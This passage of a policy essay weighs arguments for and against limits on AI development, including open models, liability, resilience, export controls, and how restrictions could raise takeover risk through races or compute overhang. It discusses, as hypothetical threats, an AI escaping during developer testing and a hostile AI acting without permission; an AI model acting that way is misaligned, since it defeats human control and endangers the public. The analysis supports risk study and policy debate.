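Restricting the model might not keep it from dangerous people, who could steal it, bribe an employee or seek a senior job at a company that had it. A large firm could also train its own. Howard estimated in 2023 that this would cost around $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford.

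Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. Whoever did harm with a model would be liable. Operators would have to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect likely targets, such as machines that print DNA. Experts everywhere could use open models to find threats and defend against them, much as outside programmers help find flaws in open-source software.

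Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for doubting that society should rely on limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI to spread slowly in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

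They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If this forecast is right, any defence that depends on keeping models scarce will fail. The history of export controls offers some support. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

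Several of these claims hold even if takeover is a real risk, but others depend on people staying in charge.

| Claim | If takeover is a real risk |
|---|---|
| Licensing can concentrate power | Holds, and a coup could make an AI takeover easier |
| Models leak | Holds, but is also a reason not to train a dangerous one |
| Society should protect likely targets | Holds, because an AI might attack the same targets |
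| Developing a model does no harm until someone uses it | Fails, because developers run models during training and testing |
| Liability deters harm | Fails for the takeover itself, since no court could punish anyone afterwards |
| Open models help defenders more than attackers | Uncertain, and one undefended weakness might be enough |
| Slow adoption limits the damage | Holds for economic disruption, but not for an AI that acts without permission |

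Howard's claim about development is the most serious mistake here. Developers often test new models as agents with access to tools and other computers. If an AI escaped at that stage, as Barten and Martin fear, a law that regulated only customers' use would apply too late to prevent it.

Slow adoption also offers less protection than it appears to. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but a hostile AI would not need the hospital's approval to act. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. These findings are some evidence against imminent runaway progress in AI research, but they are less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

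Resilience is worth building whichever side is right about takeover, and it is compatible with limits on access. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detecting biological threats, tracing attackers and responding to outbreaks. It also covers governing biological data and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which can restrict access. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They object to making slower progress the main defence, or to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

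### How limits could increase the risk of takeover

Badly designed limits could hinder safety research. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with short invented stories. In one, a regulator objects that a new model is worse at recognising some faces, so a manager orders a safety researcher to stop looking for dangerous abilities in the model and work only on getting it past the regulator. In another, officials approve huge training runs for defence contractors but refuse computing power for a harmless study of how a model works.

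The essay's stories aren't evidence, though it also cites a real parallel in American environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. The June order against Anthropic is a closer example, because it covered the company's foreign employees and made no exception for safety work. The best reply is that lawmakers can write exemptions, but these help only if officials grant them quickly. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, and researchers could keep studying existing models.

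Limits could also slow careful developers more than careless ones. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are competing to build a powerful system, and whichever builds it first decides the outcome. The risk of takeover is 2% if the careful company wins and 20% if the careless one does. If the careful company has a 70% chance of winning, the overall risk is 7.4%. A rule that slowed only the careful company and cut its chance to 40% would raise the overall risk to 12.8%. If the rule instead slowed both equally and the extra time halved each company's risk, the overall risk would fall to 3.7%.

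Voluntary limits are the most likely to have this perverse effect. OpenAI agreed to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, but a less cooperative company could have refused. A binding rule that covers careless developers avoids the problem within one country, though not abroad. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the United States bans most AI work, and researchers move to countries that care less about safety. Within four years the world faces the same danger, but from less careful developers. The story assumes those countries could get enough advanced chips, which a coalition that controlled the supply chain might prevent.

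Authoritarian states might catch up in AI while democracies hold back. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this, and doubts that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. That danger is different from an AI takeover, since a dictator might keep firm control of AI. Authoritarian states catching up raises the risk of an AI takeover mainly if the state that takes the lead is less careful, or if fear of losing makes everyone rush.

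In principle, an agreement could freeze every country in its current position, but it would need good verification, and approving new models might still reveal the leader's methods. Continuing to race doesn't guarantee a lead either. If Christiano is right that the companies have poor security, a rival could steal much of what the leader builds.

Lifting a limit on AI training could cause a sudden jump in capability, because chips and better methods would have accumulated while nobody could use them for large training runs. If a ceiling on training lasted five years, while chip stocks kept growing 2.5-fold a year to run existing models and algorithms improved threefold a year, developers would end up with about 24,000 times as much effective compute as when the limit began. Without the limit, they might have scaled up in many smaller steps, with some chance to notice problems along the way.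 Carlsmith includes this "overhang" among the ways restraint could harm a society that hasn't had time to adapt.

The growth rates in this example are probably too high, since a ceiling would reduce both the demand for chips and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the limit also covered research and chip production, much less would accumulate. Governments could also raise the ceiling tenfold at a time and require a new safety case at each step, so even a 24,000-fold increase would take five steps.

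A temporary limit works only if it ends as planned. Carlsmith fears that countries unable to check one another's research would secretly continue it. If the agreement then collapsed, neither side would know how far ahead the other was, and both would have reason to use at once everything they had saved up.
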